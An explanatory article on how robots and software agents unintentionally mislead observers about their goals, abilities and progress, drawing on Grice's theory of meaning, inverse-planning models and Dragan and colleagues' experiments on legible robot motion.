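# How robots and software agents mislead observers by their actions without intending to

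## How an action can give a false impression without intent

People who watch a robot or a software agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as editing files or booking a trip) draw conclusions from its actions about where it is heading, what it can do, and whether it has finished. Some of these conclusions are false. A false belief formed this way is an unintended false impression if neither the agent nor its designers aimed to produce it, which is often the case. An observer is anyone who sees the actions and draws conclusions from them, whether or not the agent is addressing that person. The problem is older than robots, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from philosophers who were writing only about people.

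In an example from Immanuel Kant's lectures on ethics, someone packs a bag as though going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. The thief sees the packing, concludes that the house will soon be empty, comes to rob it and is caught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) cites the case to show that a person can give someone a false belief without saying anything. Kant based the lectures on another philosopher's textbooks, and Mahon (2003), in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*, warns against assuming that everything in the lectures was Kant's own position.

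The packer might instead be clearing out a cupboard and using the suitcase only because it was handy. The thief at the window would see the same shirts go into the same suitcase and draw the same wrong conclusion, that the packer is about to travel. The thief's reasoning is as good as before, since people who fold shirts into a suitcase usually are about to travel. Working back from an action to the goal that would make it sensible is ordinary, and researchers call it inverse planning. The two cases look the same from the window and differ only in what the packer intended.

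An action can create a false belief without stating anything. On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so packing a bag, wearing a wig or faking a limp cannot be a lie. A false belief doesn't require an addressee either, since people can also mislead someone who is merely listening in. Similarly, a robot crossing a hotel lobby states nothing and addresses nobody, but everyone in the lobby can still form beliefs about it.

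### Deliberate, inadvertent and mistaken misleading

"Without intent" covers two different situations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example of each. The first is inadvertent misleading. Steffi believes that there is a talk on Friday about David Lewis, the philosopher, and the Christians. She tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", and Paul concludes that it is about C. S. Lewis, the author of the Narnia books. Steffi's belief and her sentence were both true, but Paul understood the sentence in a way she had not foreseen.

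In the companion example, Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. Paul understands her correctly, but she has passed on her own error, which is mistaken misleading. In the Lewis example, the misleading would be deliberate if Steffi knew which Lewis Paul would think of and left out the first name for that reason.

The bag example works the same way. Someone who packs a bag to catch a thief misleads the watcher deliberately, while someone who packs it to clear out a cupboard does so inadvertently. In a mistaken case, the packer plans to take the evening train, not knowing that the railway has cancelled it, so both the packer and the watcher wrongly believe the house will be empty that night.

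These two kinds of mistake have different remedies. Steffi could have prevented the confusion over Lewis by thinking about how Paul would hear the name, but she could have avoided the mistake about the talk, which she wrongly thought was not happening, only by checking the programme. Similarly, when a delivery robot swings wide to avoid a wet patch and looks as though it is turning into a side corridor, its software has the correct route and only the onlooker is wrong. If the robot drives towards a door that builders have since bricked up, it passes on an error in its own map, which better predictions of what onlookers will think would not correct.

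With a machine, unlike with Steffi, the intention may be someone else's. A designer who adds a delay so that a program will seem to be thinking hard has deliberately misled its users, whether or not the program has intentions of its own. A false impression therefore counts as unintended only if neither the agent nor its designers meant to create it.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive without meaning to. "Mislead" is the safer word here, because those who hold that deception must be intentional use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, intentionally or not.

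### Two kinds of meaning, and a gap between them

The claim that the half-packed suitcase "meant" its owner was leaving needs care, because "mean" has more than one sense. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes two. In "those spots mean measles", the spots have natural meaning. Nobody can sensibly add "but he hasn't got measles", because if there are no measles, the spots did not mean measles. In "those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full", the rings have non-natural meaning. A speaker can sensibly add that the bus isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. The rings still meant that the bus was full, because somebody meant that by them, or at least should have.

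Grice then argued that meaning something in the non-natural way takes more than wanting to cause a belief. In one of his examples, I leave B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. The handkerchief does not mean that B is the murderer, partly because meaning also requires the detective to recognise what I am trying to do. Even recognition is not quite enough. If I show Mr. X a photograph of another man being over-familiar with Mrs. X, it will have its effect whatever Mr. X makes of my motives, just as it would if I had left it in the room by accident. If I draw a picture instead, the effect depends on whether Mr. X takes me to be telling him something or merely doodling, so only the drawing has non-natural meaning. Roughly, a person means something by an act when they intend it to produce a belief (or some other effect) in an audience through the audience's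 recognition of that intention. A policeman who stops a car by waving fits this account, but one who stops it by standing in the road does not.

Packing the suitcase fails this test in both cases. The person clearing a cupboard has no intention towards the watcher. Kant's thief-catcher does intend to mislead the thief, but the trap works only if the thief doesn't recognize that intention, as with a handkerchief planted to mislead a detective. The packing doesn't naturally mean that someone is leaving either, because natural meaning requires the thing meant to be true, and nobody is leaving.

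So a false impression from an action fits neither of Grice's categories, natural and non-natural meaning. The closest example in his 1957 paper is the tail coat. People tend to put one on when they are about to go to a dance, so onlookers who see someone do this will conclude that the person is going to one. Grice denied that putting on the coat therefore means, in the non-natural sense, that the wearer is going to a dance. Observers have learned to rely on a regularity, and when it fails one evening, they form a false belief that nobody intended to give them.

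Most of what a machine visibly does is like the tail coat, but a car's indicator light is much closer to the bell on the bus, since engineers put it there to tell other people something. Grice noticed that such cases are awkward. It sounds right to say that a red traffic light means that the traffic is to stop, and odd to say that somebody at the town council meant it by that particular change of the light, yet some reference to somebody's intentions seems to remain. The driver behind may draw the same conclusion from the indicator as from a slow drift towards the edge of the lane, but only the indicator is a message.

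### Implicature, and four screws

Grice's better-known work is on what people convey without saying it. In the central example from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), a driver standing by a stopped car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers "There is a garage round the corner". The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the driver infers that the passer-by thinks it is, or at least might be, open with petrol to sell, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant. Grice called what the passer-by conveys in this way an implicature.

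A hearer works out what a speaker means by relying on what Grice named the Cooperative Principle, which is roughly the assumption that people in a conversation contribute what its purpose requires at that stage. This includes more specific expectations that a contribution will be true, relevant, clear, and informative enough but not too much so. When a remark seems to fall short of these expectations, the hearer looks for something the speaker could be thinking that would make the remark meet them.

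Grice did not think these expectations were limited to talk, which makes them useful for thinking about robots. He saw talking as one kind of purposeful behaviour and thought similar expectations apply to actions without words. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If we are making a cake and I need sugar, I don't expect you to hand me salt. I don't expect a good book or even an oven cloth either, although the cloth might be useful later. I also expect you to make it clear what you are contributing and to do it promptly.

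Grice also remarked that people expect more, and more specific things, of someone who has joined in. A stranded motorist has some hope that a passer-by will help, but expects more of a person who is already tinkering under the bonnet. The two also usually understand that the helper will not leave until both are content to stop.

Suppose now that the helper hands over six screws, two more than the mechanic needs. Grice observed that in conversation, a listener who gets more information than necessary may be misled into thinking that the excess has some particular point. The mechanic might similarly hunt for two more holes. Experiments would have to show whether people bring such expectations to a robot that passes them parts. If they do, they will take two extra screws from a faulty counter as advice to use them.

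### Why the six screws are not an implicature

Strictly speaking, the robot did not "implicate" two more holes, although the mechanic's reasoning resembles that of the driver who was out of petrol. Part of the reason is the technicality that Grice defined implicature as meaning one thing by saying another, and a robot that hands over screws has said nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* points out that this definition also excludes some close relatives, such as what people convey by asking a question or keeping silent. The definition could be relaxed without much harm.

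An action can give a false impression without intent because implicating and inferring are different acts by different parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a speaker who implicates something expresses a belief, and a hearer who infers something forms one. Normally the hearer infers what the speaker implicated, but with the six screws only the inferring took place.

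This can happen with words as well, as an example invented by the philosopher Jennifer Saul shows. Felix is a good philosopher and a good typist. A teacher, believing that Felix wants a job as a typist, writes a short reference that praises his typing and his regular attendance at tutorials. But Felix has applied for a philosophy job. The appointments committee notices that the letter doesn't mention philosophy and concludes that the teacher thinks Felix is no good at it. Given what they knew, they could hardly have concluded anything else. But Grice's definition of conversational implicature requires the speaker to think that the hearer can work out the implied message, and the teacher didn't know there was one. Saul calls the result an "audience-implicature", a message that the audience infers without the speaker intending it, and does not count it as a conversational implicature proper.

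*Writing Letters in the Age of Grice* (Bianchi, 2013) describes a rival, normative view, on which an implicature is whatever the text licenses a reader to conclude, regardless of what the speaker intended. Marina Sbisà holds a version of this view, on which speakers can be wrong about what they have implicated. Bianchi rejects it, partly because of Grice's own wording. In Grice's model, a hearer works out an implicature partly by reasoning that the speaker "intends me to think, or is at least willing to allow me to think" what is implicated. The teacher who wrote for Felix neither intended the committee's conclusion nor was willing to allow it.

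Bianchi's reading of Grice seems the better one. But the normative view, unlike one based on intention, distinguishes reasonable unintended conclusions from silly ones. If a committee read the same letter and decided that Felix was a spy, the mistake would be the committee's own fault. Bianchi's quotation also suggests a borderline case. Suppose the person clearing the cupboard sees the thief at the window, guesses what the thief must be thinking, and carries on folding shirts. That person still isn't trying to cause the false belief but is now willing to allow it, so "unintended" seems less accurate.

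A convention can also give a signal a meaning its sender doesn't know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature gives the example of a speaker who tells a wife "Your husband saw a woman". English speakers would normally take the woman to be someone other than the wife, so a speaker who doesn't know this can mislead without noticing. A manufacturer makes a similar mistake by choosing a red light to show that a robot is charging if the people around it take red to mean a fault.

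Even between cooperative people who share a language, this reasoning is less reliable than it looks. When a speaker says "some athletes smoke", hearers commonly and correctly infer that the speaker thinks not all of them do, because otherwise the speaker would have made the stronger claim. But the same steps also lead to the conclusion that it is not the case that several do, which speakers hardly ever mean. Critics of Grice treat this as a flaw in his theory. For people observing machines, it is more of a practical warning, because they have a lifetime of practice in knowing which of these conclusions to draw from what other people say, but may have very little practice with a robot's movements.

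An observer treats a machine's action as an attempt to communicate, looks for a message that would explain it, and arrives at a meaning that no one intended. It is therefore more accurate to speak of what the action *seems* to communicate.

### What an impression can be about

The beliefs observers form this way concern the agent's goal, ability, willingness, or progress. Household and office machines give false impressions of all four kinds. A robot vacuum cleaner that rolls towards the kitchen seems to be about to clean it, when its battery is low and it is returning to the charging dock there. A telephone menu with a fluent recorded voice leads callers to think they can answer in whole sentences, although it registers only key presses. A lift that passes a floor where someone is waiting seems to be refusing the call, when it is full and will be back in a minute. A washing machine that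 falls silent between the rinse and the spin seems to have finished.

A lift has no will, so "willingness" here means the observer's expectation about whether a machine will do something that it is able to do. It is useful to distinguish this from ability because people act on the two differently. Someone who decides that the lift cannot stop at the fourth floor takes the stairs from then on, while someone who thinks that it could have stopped but didn't presses the button again. The same movement can also lead to any of these beliefs. When a robot arm stops halfway to a cup, one onlooker may decide that it was reaching for the spoon all along, another that the cup is too heavy for it, and a third that it is holding back because a hand is in the way. A fourth may think that the job is done and start clearing the table.

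## How observers work out goals and messages from actions

People who watch the same robot arm stop halfway to a cup can come away with different beliefs, because the movement alone doesn't show its purpose. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, describe this as an inverse problem, one in which the evidence fits many answers. A friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and the pouring alone doesn't show which. The paper compares this with vision. Countless arrangements of solid objects would cast the same flat image on the retina, and the visual system chooses among them by assuming, for instance, that light comes from above. This is usually true, but a lamp on the floor can make a dent look like a bump. An observer of actions also needs an assumption to choose among the possible goals, and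 will go wrong when it fails.

### The principle of rational action

Gergely and Csibra proposed that observers assume actions are efficient. Under their principle of rational action, a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most sensible way to reach that goal in the circumstances.

Some of the evidence comes from infants. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describe an experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle. The infants then looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it moved in a straight line, although the jump was familiar and the straight line was new. Researchers commonly read longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to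 have been surprised that the circle jumped when there was nothing to jump over.

The principle links an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation, so an observer who knows any two of these can work out the third. For example, an observer who sees a robot swing wide across a floor and knows the floor is clear can infer where the robot is going. If the observer knows the destination and that the floor is clear, they can predict the robot's path. If they know the destination and see the robot swing wide, they can infer that something on the floor is in its way.

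Observers can infer a robot's goal from its actions without thinking that it has a mind. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, argue that one-year-olds relate actions to goals and circumstances without attributing mental states. In the studies they review, infants reason this way about hands, puppets, robots and plain geometric shapes. An adult who is sure that a robot vacuum cleaner has no mind can still be misled about where it is going.

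People also have quicker methods. They can use association, expecting an action to have its usual effect. Grice's tail coat, for example, suggests a dance because people usually put one on before a dance. People can also simulate, asking what goal they would have if they moved that way. Simulation works to the extent that the actor has the same body and limits as the observer, which is largely true of other people but much less so of a robot arm that can turn its wrist all the way round. Reasoning from efficiency works better for unfamiliar actors and new actions, but it needs more information. Csibra and Gergely note that an observer who knows too little about the actor's constraints or the situation may infer the wrong goal.

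### Inverse planning, and how well it fits people

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation and compared its results with people's judgments. Their model of an observer includes a theory of how an agent plans. In their mazes, until the agent reaches its goal, it receives a penalty of 1 for each straight step, √2 for each diagonal step and 1 for standing still. For each possible goal, the theory gives the probability of each step, with efficient steps more probable than wasteful ones. A number called β sets the size of this difference, from an agent that wanders when β is low to one that almost always takes the best step when β is high.

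The observer then runs the theory backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every goal on the list and scales the results so that they add up to 1. The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal seemed before anything moved.

The first experiment used 99 short animations of a dot moving through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. Letters marked three possible goals, and a wall rose from the bottom edge. Baker and colleagues told 16 volunteers at MIT that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was.

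In one comparison, people judged an alien's goal partly by whether it had passed up a shorter path. When the wall was solid, an alien that went round the top was on the shortest way to both A and B, and people rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap, the same movement made people rate B much lower, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and then said which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal up to four times and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's average judgments and the predictions of four models. The last model involves no planning and treats whatever the latest step pointed towards as the goal.

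| Model | Judging the goal partway | Judging it in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

These are very good fits, though the simple rule in the bottom row does nearly as well as the best planning model in the first column. The two made similar predictions for most of the animations. The difference in fit came from cases where the alien's latest steps pointed equally towards A and B but it had earlier gone round a wall with a gap in it. People remembered the detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about the same probability.

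The third experiment is the most relevant to false impressions. When an alien made a detour that no obstacle explained, people concluded that it had wanted to visit the place where it turned, and expected it to go there again. They were more confident when the detour was longer, and when the alien passed through the same spot from different starting places. A robot can give the same impression by accident. If a hospital robot's map still contains a trolley that somebody wheeled away last month, the robot will steer around the same empty patch of corridor every day, from both directions. Observers would then have strong evidence that the robot has an errand there, even though it is only avoiding the missing trolley.

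These results come from simple mazes, and the participants knew from the start that the dots were intelligent and had goals. Baker and colleagues also needed different assumptions about goals to fit participants' judgments in different experiments, although in each one the best-fitting assumption was also the one that best explained the dots' movements. More importantly, the correlations show that people reason much as the model does, not that they are right, so someone could follow the model exactly and still be wrong about a particular robot.

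The same calculation can include words as well as actions. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed 120 people a human and a robot working together to fetch one of four coloured gems. Half of the participants also saw what the human had said at the start, such as a request for the blue key. The inferences of the paper's model correlated at 0.96 with people's, and instructions led to faster and more certain conclusions. Observers of a silent robot have only its actions to go on, so they reach conclusions more slowly and with less certainty.

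### From a path to a probability

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, applied this way of thinking to robot motion, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics at length. They start from a cost function, a rule that gives each path a number for its effort. This number might be the length of the path, or might also include a penalty for passing close to obstacles. The relevant cost function is the one the observer *expects* the robot to follow.

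The observer expects cheap paths but isn't astonished by slightly dearer ones, so the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost:

P(path) ∝ exp(−cost of the path)

Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less probable. Now suppose the robot has started at S and reached a point Q. For each goal G, the observer asks what share of all the paths from S to G, weighted by their probabilities, would begin with the stretch that the robot has just covered. Adding up every possible path is hard, so Dragan and Srinivasa use an approximation that keeps only the cheapest one. Together with the prior P(G), this gives

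P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−cost so far − cheapest cost from Q to G) / exp(−cheapest cost from S to G)

The fraction compares the effort of reaching G by way of the observed path with the effort of taking the best route from the start. It is 1 if the robot has lost nothing by coming to Q on its way to G, and smaller if the robot has wasted effort.

The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer scales the results to add up to 1. The calculation therefore shows only which goal on the list makes the path look least odd, not how odd the path has been in itself.

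### A spill on the floor

Suppose a robot can fetch either of two cups, A and B, each 10 units away. Only distance matters when comparing routes, and an observer initially considers both cups equally likely to be the goal. The robot's goal is A, but a spill blocks the direct route, so it goes 4 units towards B, then turns and travels the remaining 8 units to A. What should the observer believe at the moment of the turn?

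At that point B is 6 units away. The path so far plus the rest of the way to B comes to 4 + 6 = 10, the same as the direct route from the start, so B gets a weight of 1. For A the total is 4 + 8 = 12, but an observer who can't see the spill thinks a robot bound for A could have taken a direct route of 10. A's weight is therefore exp(−12)/exp(−10) = exp(−2), or about 0.14. After scaling the two weights to sum to 1, the observer gives a probability of 88% to B, which is the wrong cup, and 12% to A, even though the reasoning is sound.

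An observer who sees the spill knows that the shortest route from the start to A has length 12. The robot's path so far fits a shortest route to either cup, so both weights are 1 and each cup gets 50%. The observer therefore knows that it can't yet tell which cup the robot is heading for.

The figure of 88% depends on how strict the observer thinks the robot is about saving effort. In Baker and colleagues' model, β sets this strictness. If each unit of distance counted half as much, the weight of A would be exp(−1) and the observer would give B a probability of 73%. If it counted double, the probability would be 98%. People who think of machines as precise will treat every detour as significant, so they will be more confident than others in whatever false conclusion a detour suggests.

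### Why the expected path can hide the goal

Always moving as people expect doesn't guarantee that a robot will avoid such trouble. Dragan and colleagues showed this by distinguishing two properties that researchers had tended to treat as one, predictability and legibility. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect it. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and correctly from watching the robot move.

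Dragan and Srinivasa use handwriting to explain the difference between predictable and legible robot motion. People write in a diary in whatever way comes easily, and this handwriting is predictable because it is what a friend who opened the diary would expect. When they write for someone else, they form the letters more carefully, which makes the writing legible.

Predictability has a simple score, which is highest for the cheapest path:

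Predictability(path) = exp(−cost of the path)

The legibility score follows the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, from the beginning of the movement to its end, and takes a weighted average:

Legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger at earlier moments because any robot's goal is obvious once the robot reaches it. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's total duration, so the weight shrinks steadily to zero.

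In the cups example, if the robot moves at a steady speed, the direct path to A on a dry floor has a legibility of about 0.78. For an observer who can't see the spill, the path round it has a legibility of only about 0.42, because the misleading part comes first, when the weight is greatest. The same detour at the end of the journey would have reduced legibility much less.

Predictability and legibility conflict whenever the expected path to one goal is also a fairly good path to another. Here the cups are about 50 degrees apart as seen from the robot. After the robot has gone 4 units straight towards A on a dry floor, the observer gives A a probability of 88%. If the robot instead sets off 20 degrees wide of A, on the side away from B, the observer gives A 95% after 4 units. This path is more legible, but it makes the whole trip about 0.4 units longer and is less predictable, because it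 is less like what an observer who knew the goal would have expected. If the cups were closer together, the observer would learn even less from the direct path about which one the robot was after, and the robot would have to exaggerate more.

Animators have long exaggerated movements to make them readable. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that their robot's exaggerated movements came from maximising the legibility score, and that nobody programmed them in. Sometimes, though, the direct path is also legible. With only one cup on the table, a direct reach makes the goal clear. With three cups in a row, the most legible way for the robot to reach the middle one is straight at it, since curving to either side would suggest it was reaching for one of the others.

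Maximizing the legibility score without a limit produces absurd movements. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with two goals and a cost function that rises with the square of speed, the robot can always raise its score by swinging out further, though this also keeps raising the cost. Because of the cancellation described above, the model only compares A with B and leaves out the possibility that the robot is going to neither. Real observers do consider that possibility when a path looks strange, so a robot that plans with this score needs a limit on how far it can stray from the expected path.

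### Observers who look for a message

The observer described so far is a literal one, who assumes that the robot is just going somewhere. A pragmatic observer assumes that the agent also chose its action to show something, much as Grice's stranded driver assumed that the passer-by had mentioned the garage for a reason.

People act differently when they mean to show something. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, compared people carrying out a task with people demonstrating it to someone else, and found that the demonstrators changed their behaviour in the ways that a model of teaching predicted. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, notes that people also start to teach a robot when they know it is trying to learn from them. An observer who takes into account that people are teaching can learn more from the same movement.

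Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, argue that people identify messages by looking for movements that would be a poor way to achieve any physical goal. A hand wave, for example, is repetitive and doesn't move or fetch anything. Participants in the study tended to see such movements, particularly repetitive ones, as communicative. If people apply the same test to machines, a robot arm that rocks back and forth because of a badly tuned motor will look like it is signalling to them.

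An object can convey a message after the person who placed it has left, as when a hat on a chair shows that the seat is taken. In *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023) studied small obstacles placed as a request to keep out. People in the United States and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people of the Bolivian Amazon, could infer the request without relying on a convention. A delivery robot that sets down a crate in front of a door because its battery is running out could therefore lead people to think they are being asked to keep out.

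Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, wrote down literal and pragmatic reasoning about placed objects as formulas and tested both. In their game, one player puts identical-looking keys on trays in a room, and another player has to work out which key opens which door. The literal user goes by distance alone:

P(key opens door | key on tray) ∝ exp(−β × distance from the start to the door by way of the tray)

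The pragmatic designer chooses a tray to keep the walk short and to bring the literal user's beliefs close to the truth. The pragmatic user then works out which door would have led a helpful designer to choose that tray.

Sixty people played the designer and 50 others played the user, across 30 scenarios. In one scenario, the key lay on a tray equally far from both doors. The literal model was split evenly between the doors, but people favoured door 2 because the designer hadn't used a tray on the left that would have pointed clearly to door 1. The unused tray served as evidence, like the unused gap in the wall in the 2009 mazes, but because it would have been a clear signal rather than an easy route.

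The pragmatic model correlated with the designers' choices at 0.95 and the literal model at only 0.32, so the designers were clearly thinking of their audience. For the users, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.91, so distance alone explains most of what they concluded. Ying and colleagues had also told the users that another human had arranged the room to help them. The experiment shows that people can read placements pragmatically when they know there is a helper, but it did not test whether they do so when a robot has merely put something down.

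There may also be more than one way of being pragmatic. In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (Yun, Stacy and Gao, 2021), students sent one-word clues, such as "circle" or "red", to a partner who could fetch objects on a grid. A barrier near the partner put one object out of easy reach, leaving only one circle that made sense for the partner to fetch. In the simpler trials, students chose the clue that relied on this 91% of the time, compared with 77% when the barrier was near themselves. A standard model of pragmatic speech almost never chose it. The students seem to have divided up the work first and then picked a word that was clear within the partner's share. The study was small, with 21 students after exclusions, and the effect on the choice of clue disappeared in harder trials. Still, it suggests that what an action seems to communicate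 depends partly on whose job the observer thinks the task is.

### The spill again, with two ways round

Suppose the pragmatic observer watches the robot and the cups, and there are two ways round the spill, each with a path cost of 12. One passes through Q, as before, and the other goes round the far side. A robot bound for B always passes through Q.

The formula that scores only the best route to each cup gives the same result whether a cup has one such route or two, so the observer has to estimate directly what share of the robots bound for each cup would come this way. All of the robots bound for B would, as would half of those bound for A if they choose between its two routes at random. The weights are therefore 1/2 for A and 1 for B, which gives A a probability of 1/3.

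A pragmatic observer also considers that a robot that wanted people to know it was going to A would take the far side, where nobody could mistake it for a robot bound for B. Suppose the observer expects a robot bound for A to do this nine times in ten. Only one in ten of those robots would then come through Q, so the weights for A and B are 1/10 and 1, and the observer gives A a probability of about 9%.

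| What the observer at the turn knows or assumes | Weight of A | Weight of B | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the spill | 0.14 | 1 | 12% |
| Sees the spill and considers only the cheapest cost | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Sees the spill and two equal ways round it | 1/2 | 1 | 33% |
| Sees both ways and expects the robot to show its goal | 1/10 | 1 | 9% |

The observer in the bottom row can see the whole floor and knows every route, yet is further from the truth about where the robot is going than the observer who can't see the spill. The robot gave no signal, and the first observer took this as a sign that it was going to B. The appointments committee made the same kind of inference when it took a teacher's silence about Felix's philosophy as a judgment on it.

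### Where the inference goes wrong

Each ingredient of the calculation can be wrong, and the resulting errors differ in what it would take to correct them.

An observer can also misjudge a robot's goal by not knowing its cost function. Suppose the spill is gone and a rug lies on the direct route to A. The robot's wheels slip on rugs, so the direct route has a cost of 14, and the robot takes the route through Q, which has a cost of 12. An observer who sees the rug but considers only distance gives B the same 88% probability as the observer who couldn't see the spill. This observer needs to know that the wheels slip on rugs, and a better view of the floor wouldn't help. People may also disagree about what is easy for a robot. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected a two-armed robot called HERB to reach for an object, each person gave a different path and a different reason.

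If the robot's true goal isn't on the observer's list, the goals that are on it get its share of the probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the robot at Q is heading for a wall socket straight ahead, somewhat beyond B. An observer who has considered only the cups gives B a probability of 88%. Adding the socket, with the same prior as each cup, would lower B to 47%, the same as the socket. People sometimes add a goal to the list when a movement looks strange enough, but an ordinary-looking path doesn't prompt them to. In a test by Dragan and Srinivasa, viewers of a wildly exaggerated path were more inclined to think that the robot was going for neither of the goals shown.

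An observer's conclusion depends partly on the prior, which is how likely they thought each goal was before the robot moved. If the robot fetches cup A on nine mornings out of ten, someone who knows this and sees the spill will be 90% confident at the turn that it is going for A. Without seeing the spill, that person would still be 55% confident, so familiarity with a robot's routine can make up for a poor view. A false prior can also mislead. An observer who wrongly thinks cup A is too heavy for the robot, and so gives it a 10% chance, will stay at 10% even though the path favors neither cup. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest treating beliefs about what a robot can do as part of the prior over its goals, which means that an observer who misjudges a robot's abilities may also misjudge what it intends to do.

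*A partial view.* In the original spill example, the observer has the right list of goals, the right prior and the right idea of effort, but doesn't know about something on the floor. This error is likely with robots because they and the people around them sense different things. A laser scanner near the ground picks up a cable that a standing person would not notice. The robot can also be the one that is wrong. If it mistakes a shadow in its camera image for a spill, it makes the same detour, even though the onlooker correctly sees a dry floor. Baker and colleagues simplified their model by assuming that the agent knows its surroundings completely, and they left the agent's false beliefs to later work. An observer who makes the same assumption about a robot cannot infer that it wrongly believes there is a spill.

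The pragmatic observer of the cups assumes that the robot is signalling. When a robot turns up at Q, this observer gives A a 9% chance, which is right if half of all trips are to A and robots bound for A take the far side nine times in ten. If those robots instead choose at random, about 33, rather than nine, of every hundred robots that turn up at Q are bound for A. A literal observer can make the opposite mistake when robots do signal, expecting 33 of every hundred to be bound for A when only nine are, and so being less sure of B than the evidence allows. In this example, the literal observer is just as accurate as the pragmatic one when a robot takes the far side, because only robots bound for A ever go that way and both observers are then certain.

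Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which of these mistakes is worse in general. In their setting, a robot watches a person to learn what the person wants, and must decide whether the person is simply acting (literal) or choosing actions that teach (pedagogic). They proved that when the two share the same payoff, assuming the person is literal is more robust to being wrong. Their experiments with human behaviour pointed the same way, and showed how sensitive the pedagogic reading is to people not teaching quite as the robot expects. The proof concerns machines that interpret people, and people who interpret machines may be less free to choose their assumptions. But the risk has the same source in both directions, because the more an observer infers from an agent's choice of one action over another, the more that inference depends on the agent having made the choice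 for the observer's sake.

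## Experiments on guessing a robot's goal from its movement

In their 2013 paper, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa introduced the distinction between predictable and legible motion and tested it on human observers. Their videos showed three characters (a dot, the two-armed robot HERB and a person) reaching for one of two objects along either a predictable or a legible path. Observers watched the beginning of a reach, guessed which object it was for and said how confident they were. Overall, as the researchers had expected, the predictable path matched people's expectations better and the legible path revealed the goal sooner, so the two properties differ for real observers as well as in the formulas. However, the observers only watched, and their guesses had no consequences.

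In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), eighteen people filled tea orders beside a two-armed robot in a mock café. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which cup it was reaching for in order to collect the matching ingredients. Everyone did the task with predictable motion, legible motion and what the researchers call functional motion, which only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. Its planner searches partly at random, so the arm may twist and turn on the way.

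The main comparison used an order in which the possible cups stood close together and far from the robot. The researchers timed people from when the robot started to move until they named the right cup or reached for its ingredients. People took 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and they took longest with functional motion. When the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well. Because timing stopped only when people chose correctly, the results don't show how many had first settled on the wrong cup.

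Identifying the cup sooner didn't reliably make the whole job faster. Some people identified it early but then looked back at the robot to check, and the difference in total time between legible and predictable motion was not statistically significant. The results therefore only partly supported the hypothesis that legible motion would do best on the objective measures. People's opinions also only partly favored legible motion. They rated functional motion lowest on every scale, and 12 of the 18 preferred legible motion, but their ratings of trust and fluency did not clearly differ between legible and predictable motion.

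Comments about the functional motion describe the false impressions it gave. One person said the robot "tricked me", another that it seemed to be searching before it chose, and another that it had "a mind of its own". A couple of people rated it the most intelligent of the three. The planner did not take observers into account. However, Dragan and colleagues generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible, to bring out cases where such motion misleads by accident. The experiment therefore shows how misleading an accidental path can be, but not how often functional motion misleads. Strictly speaking, because the researchers picked the path for that reason, the impression it gave was no longer unintended.

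The researchers thought people would rate the predictable motion as closest to what they would have expected, but people tended to rate the legible motion higher. Some also wrongly said that the predictable motion had started towards the other cup. In an online follow-up, 16 people compared the two motions without having to infer a goal, and about 70% of the choices favoured the predictable one. When a movement has helped people do their task, they seem to come to believe that it was what they had expected.

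### Where the observer sits

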